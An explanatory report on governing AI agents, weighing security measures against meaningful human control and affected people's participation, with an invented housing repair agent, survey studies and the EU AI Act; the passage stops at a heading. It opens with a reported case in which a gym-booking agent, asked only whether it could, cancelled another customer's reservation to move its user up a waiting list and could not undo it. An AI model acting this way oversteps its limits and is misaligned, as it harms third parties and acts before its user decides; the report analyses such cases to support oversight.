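*AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, describes how Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the API didn't stop it from cancelling other people's reservations. It had tested this on the person in first place, the cancellation had gone through, and Andrew was now third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, the agent said it couldn't and gave a technical explanation.

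The accounts differ on what Andrew asked the agent. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked it to move him up the list. TechSpot and the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Genie in the Wild*, say he asked whether it could. Someone who asks whether a thing is possible has not yet decided to do it, so if TechSpot and Schneier are right, the agent acted before Andrew had made a decision.

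The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice that classed the incident as an example of goal misalignment and specification gaming. It advised people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when other users or outside services are involved. Companies that run online services should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale, so they should scan their software and authenticate their users properly.

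From a security point of view, the main defect was that the gym's booking system let one customer cancel another's place. Anyone with some programming skill could have done the same thing. Andrew could not easily have prevented it by restricting his agent, because an agent that books classes needs access to the booking service. IMDA had warned in May that OpenClaw's default settings are permissive and advised users to keep it away from sensitive data. That advice protects the person running the agent, but here the person harmed was a stranger.

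Someone concerned with human control would begin with that stranger, another customer whose place on the waiting list the agent used as test material. People on a waiting list wait their turn. That reason should have settled the matter, but the agent's behaviour did not reflect it. Schneier compares such agents to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended, and says he used to give this sort of case in talks as a hypothetical.

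Security and human control are separate problems here, and fixing only one could still have left other customers worse off. If the booking system had checked permissions properly, the agent could still have joined every waiting list for a month and dropped out of most of them an hour before class. No security rule would have stopped it, and other customers would still have lost out. If the system had been just as weak, but the agent had asked first and Andrew had tapped "yes", a human would have been in the loop and plainly responsible. The other customer would still have lost the place, even with Andrew's approval.

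### Do the two approaches really differ?

One objection is that the contrast is overdrawn, because people control agents through security measures such as permissions, logs and stop buttons. For example, a manager's rule that the agent may not change bank details cannot be relied on until software enforces it.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which areas of AI security matter most, and a framework for agents' permissions ranked third. They propose governing agents through structured risk management, fine-grained permissions and formal control mechanisms. Some of them work for companies that sell related services. They disclose this, and the research institute RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

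The forged message supports their view, since the overseer's judgement was of little use while a thief could choose the payee. But a permission system enforces whatever rule someone gives it, and would have enforced the housing company's four-hour target as strictly as a better one. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a security review of research on open agent systems, likewise says that designers and operators still have to decide which actions are too risky, how much access is justified and when the agent should stop. Current platforms offer much less guidance on setting those policies than on enforcing them.

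A second objection comes from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which argues that agent security is itself largely a matter of how people and agents interact. In many security decisions, the central question is whether an action matches what the user intends. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the user works, so a list of forbidden commands cannot settle it.

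A second AI model could make that judgement, and several research groups have built such judges. Wang and colleagues doubt that they can replace the user. Instructions like "fix this bug" are too vague to judge an action against, and some of the relevant context was never in the instructions, so the judge can't consider it. An attacker who can fool the agent's model may also be able to fool the judge in the same way. Wang and colleagues also report that all 21 agent products they examined rely on people for security in some form.

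Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't solve this, because missing information stays missing however capable the model is. That is convincing for things only the user knows. A better model might notice sooner that it needs to ask, but it would still have to ask the user. The evidence from existing products is weaker, because it shows that companies find approvals and permission settings practical, not that they work well. Wang and colleagues themselves call the current arrangements broken.

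If they are right, a security engineer and someone designing for human control should be working on much the same problem, at least where the user is concerned. But Wang and colleagues measure success by the user's intent. If Andrew had wanted to jump the queue, an agent that matched his intent perfectly would have removed the other customer. The housing company's tenants are in a similar position to that customer, because the company instructs the agent.

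### What enforcement leaves out

Suppose the housing company's managers decide that tenants who are behind on their rent should wait longer for non-urgent repairs. The security team enforces the rule without error, the overseers understand it, and a named director is accountable for it. The agent meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control because it tracks the company's reasons, which need not be good. The tenants can still object that nobody consulted them and that they cannot appeal.

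Human control does not by itself make a rule legitimate, but it does make clear who chose the rule, so the tenants know whom to argue with. Tenants need participation to have a real say in the rule, and a deployer can have good security and good control without offering it.

IMDA partly addresses contestability by advising organisations to give users a human contact for when the agent malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision. Such a contact could spare the tenant whose complaint the agent closed a cold night. But a contact who can reopen one complaint may have no power over the target that caused it. The advice also covers only people who use the agent, which would leave out the customer on the gym's waiting list. In IMDA's case study of the recruitment software company X0PA, recruiters can override the agent and learn to recognise candidates with unusual careers whom it may misjudge,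 so an applicant's protection depends on the recruiter noticing.

Keeping records does not ensure human control either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes paperwork that shows compliance from information that helps a competent person or institution decide when to permit, halt, reverse or contest an action. The housing company's logs would satisfy many auditors, but they are no use to a tenant who cannot see them and does not know that a one-hour rule closed her complaint.

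Some evidence suggests that people mean different things when they ask for control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares two online communities that discuss agents. Members of one wanted to know who can run what, under which constraints, and how to reverse a mistake. Members of the other, a forum about the agents' social network Moltbook, cared more about how to interpret agents' posts and whom to attribute them to. A remedy for one concern may do nothing for the other. Both groups are enthusiasts, and their idea of legitimacy is narrower than a tenant's claim to a say in repairs. Even so, if the housing company answered complaints about the one-hour rule with a security audit, it would similarly be addressing the wrong concern.

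Participation also has limits. *Resourced Authority* (2026) sets out a model for communities to govern agents, but restricts it to cases where the people concerned are identifiable, the agent's effects are mostly reversible, and the community has standing to authorise the agent. The housing company's tenants are easy to identify, but whether they have standing to authorise their landlord's agent is a legal and political question that no permission system can settle. The model lets safety controls take precedence where harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. That seems right, since tenants should not have to win a vote to get an agent to respond to a gas leak.

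Security and human control can also conflict. The agent has to know which tenants are frail to put them first, but least privilege is a reason to keep medical details away from it. IMDA describes a payroll agent whose design could help avoid this conflict. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, keeps salaries and bank details inside protected hardware, and the agent sees only reference numbers and broad categories. Staff at the housing company could likewise mark certain homes as a priority for heating without showing the agent why. Tenants would then need a way to check and correct these marks, because a missing one could leave someone in a cold home.

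## Deciding which tasks to delegate and whether to deploy

Someone has to decide whether to use an agent, and for which tasks, before anyone debates its permissions. "Should we use AI for repairs?" is too broad to answer well, because an agent that books plumbers reliably may still be a poor choice for closing complaints. A deployer will do better to list the actions the agent would take and decide on each one separately.

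### Six questions to ask before deploying

Some tasks may not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest considering other ways to deal with repetitive work, including doing less of it or dropping it, since these may carry less risk. IMDA adds that fixed workflows, in which software follows the same steps every time, suit some tasks better. The invented housing company needs only a calendar and a template to remind tenants about the yearly boiler check. It has a better case for an agent when a tenant writes three rambling paragraphs about a damp patch and someone must decide whether to send a plumber or a roofer.

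If an agent seems useful, the deployer should list every type of action it would take, including those that hardly look like decisions, such as marking a complaint as closed. Dayos, the automation company with the IT ticket agent, did this before its agent went live. According to IMDA, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos used the scores to keep the agent away from security changes, permissions and production deployments (changes to software that people are already using). It retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences, though neither figure measures how often the agent is right.

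The deployer should then ask who each action could hurt, including people who don't use the agent. It helps to picture the person a mistake would hurt most. For a heating repair, that is a frail tenant rather than the average one. A formal impact assessment can make this search more thorough, as can asking workers which tasks they would want to hand over.

Judging whether an action can be undone is harder than it looks. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it has triggered an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. The deployer should ask whether the action's effects can be undone, as well as whether the record can be corrected. For example, staff can reopen a closed heating complaint with one click, but the tenant will already have spent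 a night without heating.

The fifth question is whether anyone can judge the action in time. If each review took five minutes, checking all 1,200 of the housing company's daily actions would take each of its four overseers 25 hours a day. Checking only the 120 consequential actions would take each of them two and a half hours. The company should not delegate an action, even with an approval button, if it could seriously hurt someone, cannot be undone and cannot be judged in time.

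The last question is which decisions should stay with people however well the agent performs. The answer is longer, so it comes after the disagreement over how much risk a deployer may accept.

### Low-risk tasks only, or case by case?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner security agencies say organisations should use agents only for tasks that are both low-risk and non-sensitive, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Even for those tasks, they want organisations to deploy agents in stages. The agent starts with little access, perhaps in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and the deployer widens its access and autonomy as people learn its limits. If the agent fails, the deployer takes away some of that access.

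IMDA leaves the deployer to decide how much risk to tolerate, rather than setting such a line. The deployer first weighs factors that make a mistake worse, such as access to sensitive data, a field with little tolerance for error, and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that make a mistake more likely, such as a complex task, exposure to untrusted websites, or an outside supplier's agent that the deployer cannot fully inspect.

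These positions lead to opposite conclusions about a case from OCBC, a Singapore bank. Its private-banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses agents to read clients' tax submissions, dividend statements and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff check and approve the memo, and the agents make no decisions on credit, risk or whether to accept a client. IMDA presents this as a good example of limiting an agent's autonomy. Under the agencies' rule, the bank should not use agents for this task, even with careful review, because clients' tax records are sensitive.

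The agencies and IMDA would both permit an agent that summarises routine internal meetings and reject a single agent with unrestricted access to a company's systems. For tasks between these extremes, the agencies forbid a whole class for now, while IMDA forbids very little outright and asks for more safeguards as the risk grows. The drug company MSD also adds safeguards as risk grows. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency, gives the lowest levels a light review, and sends the middle ones through an impact assessment. It is building software that enforces policy while agents run, and wants this in place before it allows the highest levels.

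The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is not entirely consistent. It tells organisations to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, but also to require human approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, which an agent restricted in this way should never attempt. The approvals make more sense as a safeguard against agents drifting out of low-risk work, which the agencies also want controls to prevent. The agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some of their readers have already gone beyond low-risk tasks.

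An outsider can fairly easily check whether a deployer follows a ban on sensitive data, but it is harder to check whether a task is "low-risk", because the guidance does not define the term and a security team may consider only risks to systems and data. Singapore's method makes the deployer think harder about each case, but it also lets the deployer judge risks that fall on other people. A landlord, for example, may too readily accept the risk of a tenant spending a night without heating. The low-risk rule is the better default for an organisation that lacks the staff or inclination to weigh these risks properly.

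Staged deployment is sensible under either approach, although a small trial can miss many problems. Suppose the housing company had started with 400 of its 40,000 homes. In a winter month, those homes would produce about 36 consequential actions. At the company's error rate of 7.5%, two or three would be wrong, but the complaints would appear in the logs as properly closed, so staff would have to ring the tenants to discover the errors. A fault that affects one consequential action in 1,000 would probably not appear in the trial, but it would appear about every eight days across all 40,000 homes.

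### Sorting three of the repair agent's actions

Suppose the invented housing company is deciding from scratch whether its agent may book visits, spend more than £200 on a repair, and close heating complaints. The table shows the likely decision on each task under the agencies' rule, Singapore's weighing of risks, and meaningful human control.

| Action (invented) | Security agencies' rule | Singapore's weighing | Meaningful human control |
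|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an ordinary visit | Allow, starting with a few homes | Allow, because the cost is small and staff can rebook | Allow once tests show that danger, and not the tenant's tone, decides who goes first |
| Spending above £200 | Keep it from the agent, or require approval | Require approval, because payments are hard to reverse | Usually require approval, but let the agent book emergency heating repairs up to a higher limit |
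| Closing a heating complaint | Probably allow, because no money moves and staff can reopen it | Depends on whether the assessor counts the cold night as a harm | Do not allow unless the tenant confirms that the heating works or a person decides |

The verdicts differ most on closing a complaint. By the usual security measures it is the safest of the three, since it spends no money, reveals no information and changes one field in a database. A careful assessor using IMDA's factors might still stop it, because people have little tolerance for error when a home has no heating, but the method does not ensure that the assessor will consider the tenant.

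Human control can allow an agent a higher spending limit than security would. If a boiler fails at two in the morning and the only available engineer charges £350, the landlord's reasons already justify the booking, and waiting for a manager to wake up helps nobody. A security team would object that a higher limit lets a thief steal more. The company could address that concern by letting the agent book only contractors on its approved list and having a person check the bill before payment.

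Everyone regards booking a visit as safe, and it usually is, but an ordinary £95 booking left the tenant's 84-year-old mother waiting until Thursday for an engineer. Staff could have moved the appointment at any time, but nobody knew there was a reason to.

### How developers rank the risks

Agent developers make many of these choices before a deployer sees the product. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of an agent with internal or external users. Each developer picked the three principles, such as privacy or accountability, that worried them most about their product, and rated how relevant various risks were to it. In an hour-long interview, they then ranked five risks, chosen at random from those they had rated as relevant, and explained the order.

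They then drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, its causes and the controls meant to prevent them go on one side, and its consequences and the controls meant to soften them go on the other. The researchers coded the transcripts and counted how many developers raised each theme.

| Topic | Common themes, with the number of developers out of 35 |
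|---|---|
| Risks that concerned them | Inaccurate models (19); actions nobody can explain or trace (16); leaks of company or personal information (14); attacks on or damage to connected systems (10); agents breaking their rules (8) |
| Reasons to rank a risk higher | Quality of the agent's work (14); user adoption (13); failures after launch (12); regulatory compliance (11); business objectives (9) |
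| Obstacles to reducing risks | Engineering costs (22); risks that belonged to another team or lay outside their role (15); worse performance (12); competing business priorities (10); time pressure (9) |
| Controls they used | Making the agent less adaptable (15); checking its actions or output (14); showing users what it did (13); filtering data (11); restricting access (9); requiring a person to confirm or revise actions (7) |
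| Doubts about the controls | Controls that behave inconsistently (17); no mature controls (13); no good way to assess the risk (10) |

Developers' reasons for ranking a risk higher nearly all concern the product's success, with regulation as a partial exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses and threats to users' privacy. The evidence is stronger for jobs than for privacy, since 14 developers did worry about leaks of company or personal information. A deployer should not adopt a supplier's ranking of risks as its own. For example, a firm that sells repair agents to landlords will care whether landlords adopt them, but it may not consider the tenants.

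Many of the controls worked by reducing the agent's autonomy. One developer had built a flexible system for searching a company's records, found its behaviour hard to reproduce, and replaced it with a fixed workflow. Another complained that an agent becomes less valuable the more its tools are limited. Before buying an agent, a deployer should ask whether it will still be better than ordinary software once all the necessary restrictions are in place.

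The study covers only developers at one company who had already dealt with these risks, so developers elsewhere may well give them less attention. The counts also come from open conversation, so although eight developers mentioned agents breaking their rules, the other 27 may simply have talked about something else.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance.

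Such agents are at the top of their five-level scale, on which people give up a bit more control at each higher level. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and the tool's inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

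To see how autonomy affects risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the benefits and harms by the value at stake, such as accuracy, safety or privacy, and considered how each changes as autonomy increases. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But autonomy also magnifies the faults of the underlying model. An inaccuracy that makes a simple system pick the wrong tool can cause a chain of errors in a multi-step agent, and at the highest level of autonomy nothing limits the consequences.

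Their main reason for stopping short of full autonomy is that an agent free to write and run any code could override human control. They think "semi-autonomous" systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. The concern about losing control is the most persuasive part of the argument, because people who can no longer correct an agent can't fix any of its other faults.

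The broader claim that risk to people rises with autonomy needs more care, because the scale mixes autonomy with the range of actions an agent can take. Feng and colleagues' agent with only a calculator could run unsupervised for a year without hurting anyone. The scale's top level is also ambiguous. It covers any model that creates and runs code, which would include programming agents that many companies use every day. But the words "beyond predefined constraints" would exclude an agent that runs its code in a sandbox, and that narrower reading is easier to defend. The analysis is also conceptual and includes no measured rates of harm or benefit, so it can't show how much people would lose by stopping at the fourth level.

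Human involvement is often impractical at scale, as IMDA accepts, and overseers sometimes overrule a system that was right. These are good reasons not to make a person approve every action, and Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for that. Limits that people set in advance also count as control. If the housing company found that its overseers made bookings worse by second-guessing them, it should drop that approval, but it would still have no reason to let the agent rewrite its own spending limit.

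The reply is stronger when the limits cause harm, as when an emergency calls for an action that nobody foresaw. In such cases, the best a deployer can do is give the agent a quick way to reach a person and accept that getting help this way will sometimes take too long.

### Decisions to keep with people

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI,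 spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, though Axios stood by its report. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

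Amodei's distinction works well for a car, but many agents do both. Choosing a plumber's time slot is a task, but when the agent closed heating complaints after an hour of silence, it was in effect setting housing policy, one complaint at a time. A deployer can apply the distinction by separating writing a rule from applying it. For example, people should write the rule about who gets an engineer first, and the agent may then apply it.

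On that basis, the housing company should keep at least these decisions with people:

- what the agent is for, and whose needs come first when it cannot meet them all
- what the agent may do without asking, including any change to its own permissions
- whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether to keep the agent running
- any final refusal of a repair, and any appeal against one

The reason for keeping these decisions with people would remain even if agents performed better. An agent might predict more accurately than any manager which repairs can wait, but the tenants would still need somebody who can answer for the choice and change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support part of the same list for a different reason. They would forbid agents to modify their own privileges, because an agent that can widen its own access makes every other restriction unreliable.

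Dayos has a different reason for keeping its agent away from security changes. It thinks agents are not yet reliable enough, and it plans to reconsider as safeguards improve. That is reasonable for a technical task. A deployer should record its reasons for reserving each decision, or people may later use a year of good results to argue for delegating all of them.

Making staff decide every refusal would leave some tenants worse off if the agent wrongly refused fewer repairs than staff do. The company can keep most of the agent's benefit by letting it approve repairs on its own, within its spending limit, and recommend refusals to a person who can see its reasons. Managers need to set priorities only a few times a year, which takes even less time, so this much human involvement is practical.

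### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent's purpose, rather than its degree of autonomy, determines whether it falls into that class. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as recruiting and managing workers, scoring exams, scoring people for credit, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and running safety components in transport or surgical robots. An agent that sifts job applications would normally count as high-risk, while one that only books the interview rooms would not. If the invented housing company were in the EU, its repair agent would probably fall outside the class too.

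Article 14 is mainly about design. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the full text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

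- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A company could not satisfy this requirement by assigning oversight to a junior employee who is not allowed to say no.

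These duties fit a system that makes recommendations better than an agent, because an agent can take actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a rejection email that a candidate then reads. A person often needs the chance to override an agent before it acts. But neither article requires a person to approve every action, and neither provides a general rule for which decisions a deployer should not delegate.

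Article 14 makes one exception, for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, no matter how accurate the system is. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the obligations for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028.

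Most of the European standards for high-risk AI systems are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. An employer in the EU who deploys an agent to sift job applications this winter therefore has no duty in force under Article 14 or 26(2), and no official European standard for overseeing the agent.

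## Giving workers and affected people a say

Participation means that users, workers and affected people have a real say in what an agent is for, how it acts and how they can challenge its decisions. If the managers of the hypothetical housing company chose their agent's tasks carefully but made every choice themselves, tenants and staff would still have to rely on the managers' goodwill.

### Three kinds of participation

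Users participate by steering a task, such as when a property manager tells the agent to get a second quote. Most agents already allow this because they would be of little use without it.

Workers participate by helping decide how an agent is used in their jobs. Suppose the housing company employs ten schedulers, who have always taken tenants' calls and booked the contractors. The agent could take over the dull bookings and leave them the difficult ones, or they could spend all day approving its proposals. A scheduler who can refuse any proposal may still have no say in which of these jobs she gets.

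Affected people participate by influencing the rules an agent applies to them and by challenging what it does. They include both the tenant who reports a leak and the neighbour downstairs whose ceiling is getting wet.

A deployer can have meaningful human control of its agent even if workers and affected people have no say, because the agent may respond only to the deployer's reasons.

Experts who discuss responsibility for agents can also overlook these people. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of a workshop in Washington, divides responsibility among builders, integrators, platforms and end-users, groups that don't include the neighbour with the wet ceiling. In a white paper from the same institute, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) want the law to ensure recourse for affected parties,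 but that would help them only after they have been harmed.

### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a classic of urban planning, Arnstein (1969) ranked the ways American officials involved poor residents in federal programmes. On the two lowest of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people, using meetings to win support for a plan or to correct residents' behaviour. For example, public housing programmes enlisted tenant groups in clean-up campaigns, which diverted them from asking why a broken window took three months to replace in winter.

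On the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation), people can get information and give their views, but officials still make the decision. On the top three, residents can negotiate (partnership), hold most of the votes (delegated power) or run the programme themselves (citizen control).

The housing company's old rule of closing a heating complaint after an hour without a reply shows the difference between informing, consulting and sharing power. Texting tenants about the rule would have informed them, so they could have kept their phones close, but it would not have let them change the rule. Asking tenants whether an hour was long enough would have consulted them, but the company could still have kept the rule after most of them said no. To share power, the company could have agreed in writing that the agent may not treat silence as an answer without the consent of an elected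 tenants' committee. Giving tenants two seats on a board of nine would be what Arnstein calls placation rather than shared power, because the other seven members could outvote them.

Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative and admitted that it simplifies. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and residents differ among themselves in what they want, as do officials. The ladder also doesn't show which decisions people most need power over. Tenants may be content if the company just tells them how the agent words its messages, but they have a strong claim to a binding say in when it may leave a home without heating.

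### What people want to keep

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, conducted between January and May 2025, about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they knew. They first talked about their work in a recorded interview, and considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared for their jobs. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

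The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks overall, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their jobs.

Companies do not seem to follow these wishes. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator with the tasks in the survey. Tasks that workers wanted to hand over did not have significantly more matching start-ups than tasks they wanted to keep.

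The same survey introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much human involvement a task needs:

- H1: the agent handles the task alone
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement

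H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate the tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, and the same level on 26.9%.

Shao and colleagues describe the workers' choices as desired levels, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A scheduler might think that booking a roofer needs a lot of human input and still wish she never had to do it again. So the gap between workers and experts may partly reflect a disagreement about what AI can do. The experts' ratings also describe the AI of early 2025, which is now badly out of date. The question about how much workers want AI to do is a better guide to their wishes, though Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back for fear of job loss or surveillance.

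Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults a similar question about everyday life as well as work (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

People wanted AI to do none of the task in 16% of the ratings, all of it in 15%, and part of it in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average level of AI involvement they wanted was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where they wanted no AI in 32% of ratings. People also trusted an agent working alone less than they trusted a human worker or a team of both.

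Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. How much a task affected people the users cared about made no measurable difference after controlling for the other factors. This is a reason not to treat users' preferences as a substitute for those of the people affected.

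Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence for a general preference is weaker. Of the 2,156 written answers that the researchers could classify, 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked AI to carry out the task, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override its work. Other respondents may have taken this control for granted, but the survey can't show how many did.

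The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI (62% viewed it positively), and they judged imagined agents that they had never seen fail. More importantly for participation, both surveys asked only the people who would use the AI. Wheeler and colleagues' hiring scenario, for example, is about reviewing job applicants, so it measures what a recruiter would delegate but not what an applicant would accept.

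Arnstein's criticism of attitude surveys also applies here. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers didn't know what else they could have asked for. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Similarly, a scheduler who rates how much of her booking work she would hand over to an AI agent may not realise that she could ask for a share of the time saved.

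### Procedures that give people a say

A deployer should consult people before it signs a contract with a supplier, while changes are still easy to make. It can then write an impact assessment, which sets out whom the agent could harm, how, and what the deployer will do about it. Tenants and schedulers should see a draft, because they are likely to notice what managers have missed. A scheduler would know, for instance, that many older tenants never answer text messages.

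Once the agent is running, people need to know when they are dealing with it. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in May that the country's framework for agents emphasises telling users this upfront, along with what the agent can do and what data it can access. The framework is voluntary. When the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to make it enforceable in high-risk sectors, the ministry promised to keep monitoring and adjusting but did not specify any conditions.

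A notice about a particular action is more useful than a general one such as "We use AI to improve our service," which gives a tenant nothing to act on. A specific notice could tell her that an automated agent closed her complaint because she did not reply within an hour, and that she can reply to reach a person. Her downstairs neighbour needs a notice too, since he never contacted the agent.

The human contact that IMDA recommends needs the authority to change the outcome. If the tenant still disagrees, she should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The deployer also has to decide who bears the burden of waiting. If a heating appeal takes a week, the tenant may spend six nights without heating even if she wins. It would be better to reopen the complaint at once, send an engineer, and decide afterwards whether the agent was right.

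When several tenants appeal about the same issue, managers should review the rule as well as the individual cases. Otherwise the company will keep correcting decisions only for tenants who complain.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act makes some of these procedures mandatory, mostly for high-risk systems. The European Commission's pages on the Act set out two duties to inform people (*Article 26*), an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights (*Article 27*), and a right to an explanation (*Article 86*).

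| Provision | Who must act | What people get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(7) | Employers, before they use a high-risk system at work | Affected workers and their representatives learn that the employer will use the system on them | Any right to consultation or refusal |
| Article 26(11) | Deployers of listed high-risk systems that make decisions about people or help to make them | Those people learn that the deployer is using the system on them | Any right to challenge the decision |
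| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain deployers in banking and insurance | An assessment before first use, covering who might suffer harm, human oversight and complaint arrangements | Any duty to consult those people or show them the result, which goes to the authorities |
| Article 86 | Deployers whose decision, based on a listed system's output, significantly affects someone | That person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Any right to an appeal or reversal |

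None of these provisions gives anyone a share in the decision. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups in the impact assessment, which makes their involvement optional. Workers may have stronger rights under other EU and national laws. According to the European Commission's *Recital 92*, the Act leaves in place employers' duties under those laws to inform and consult their staff. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, let a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the Article 27 assessment, which saves paperwork but gives affected people no new role.

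Articles 26 and 27 apply to the listed uses from December 2027, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave its start date as 2 August 2026, and the postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers a different chapter of the Act. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed part. A careful deployer would prepare its explanations now in case the right already applies.

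*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, argues that those explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. It mentions housing among the areas where opaque systems affect consumers. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc predicts that the right to explanation will have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an existing right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

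Article 27 would not cover the repair agent because the agent is probably not high-risk, even though Recital 96 lists housing among the services that private bodies may provide in the public interest. If the company also used the agent to assign work to its schedulers and rate their performance, that use probably would be high-risk, and the company would have to tell the schedulers beforehand. The Act's separate transparency rules in Article 50 are already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. One of them requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

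### Has participation changed a deployment?

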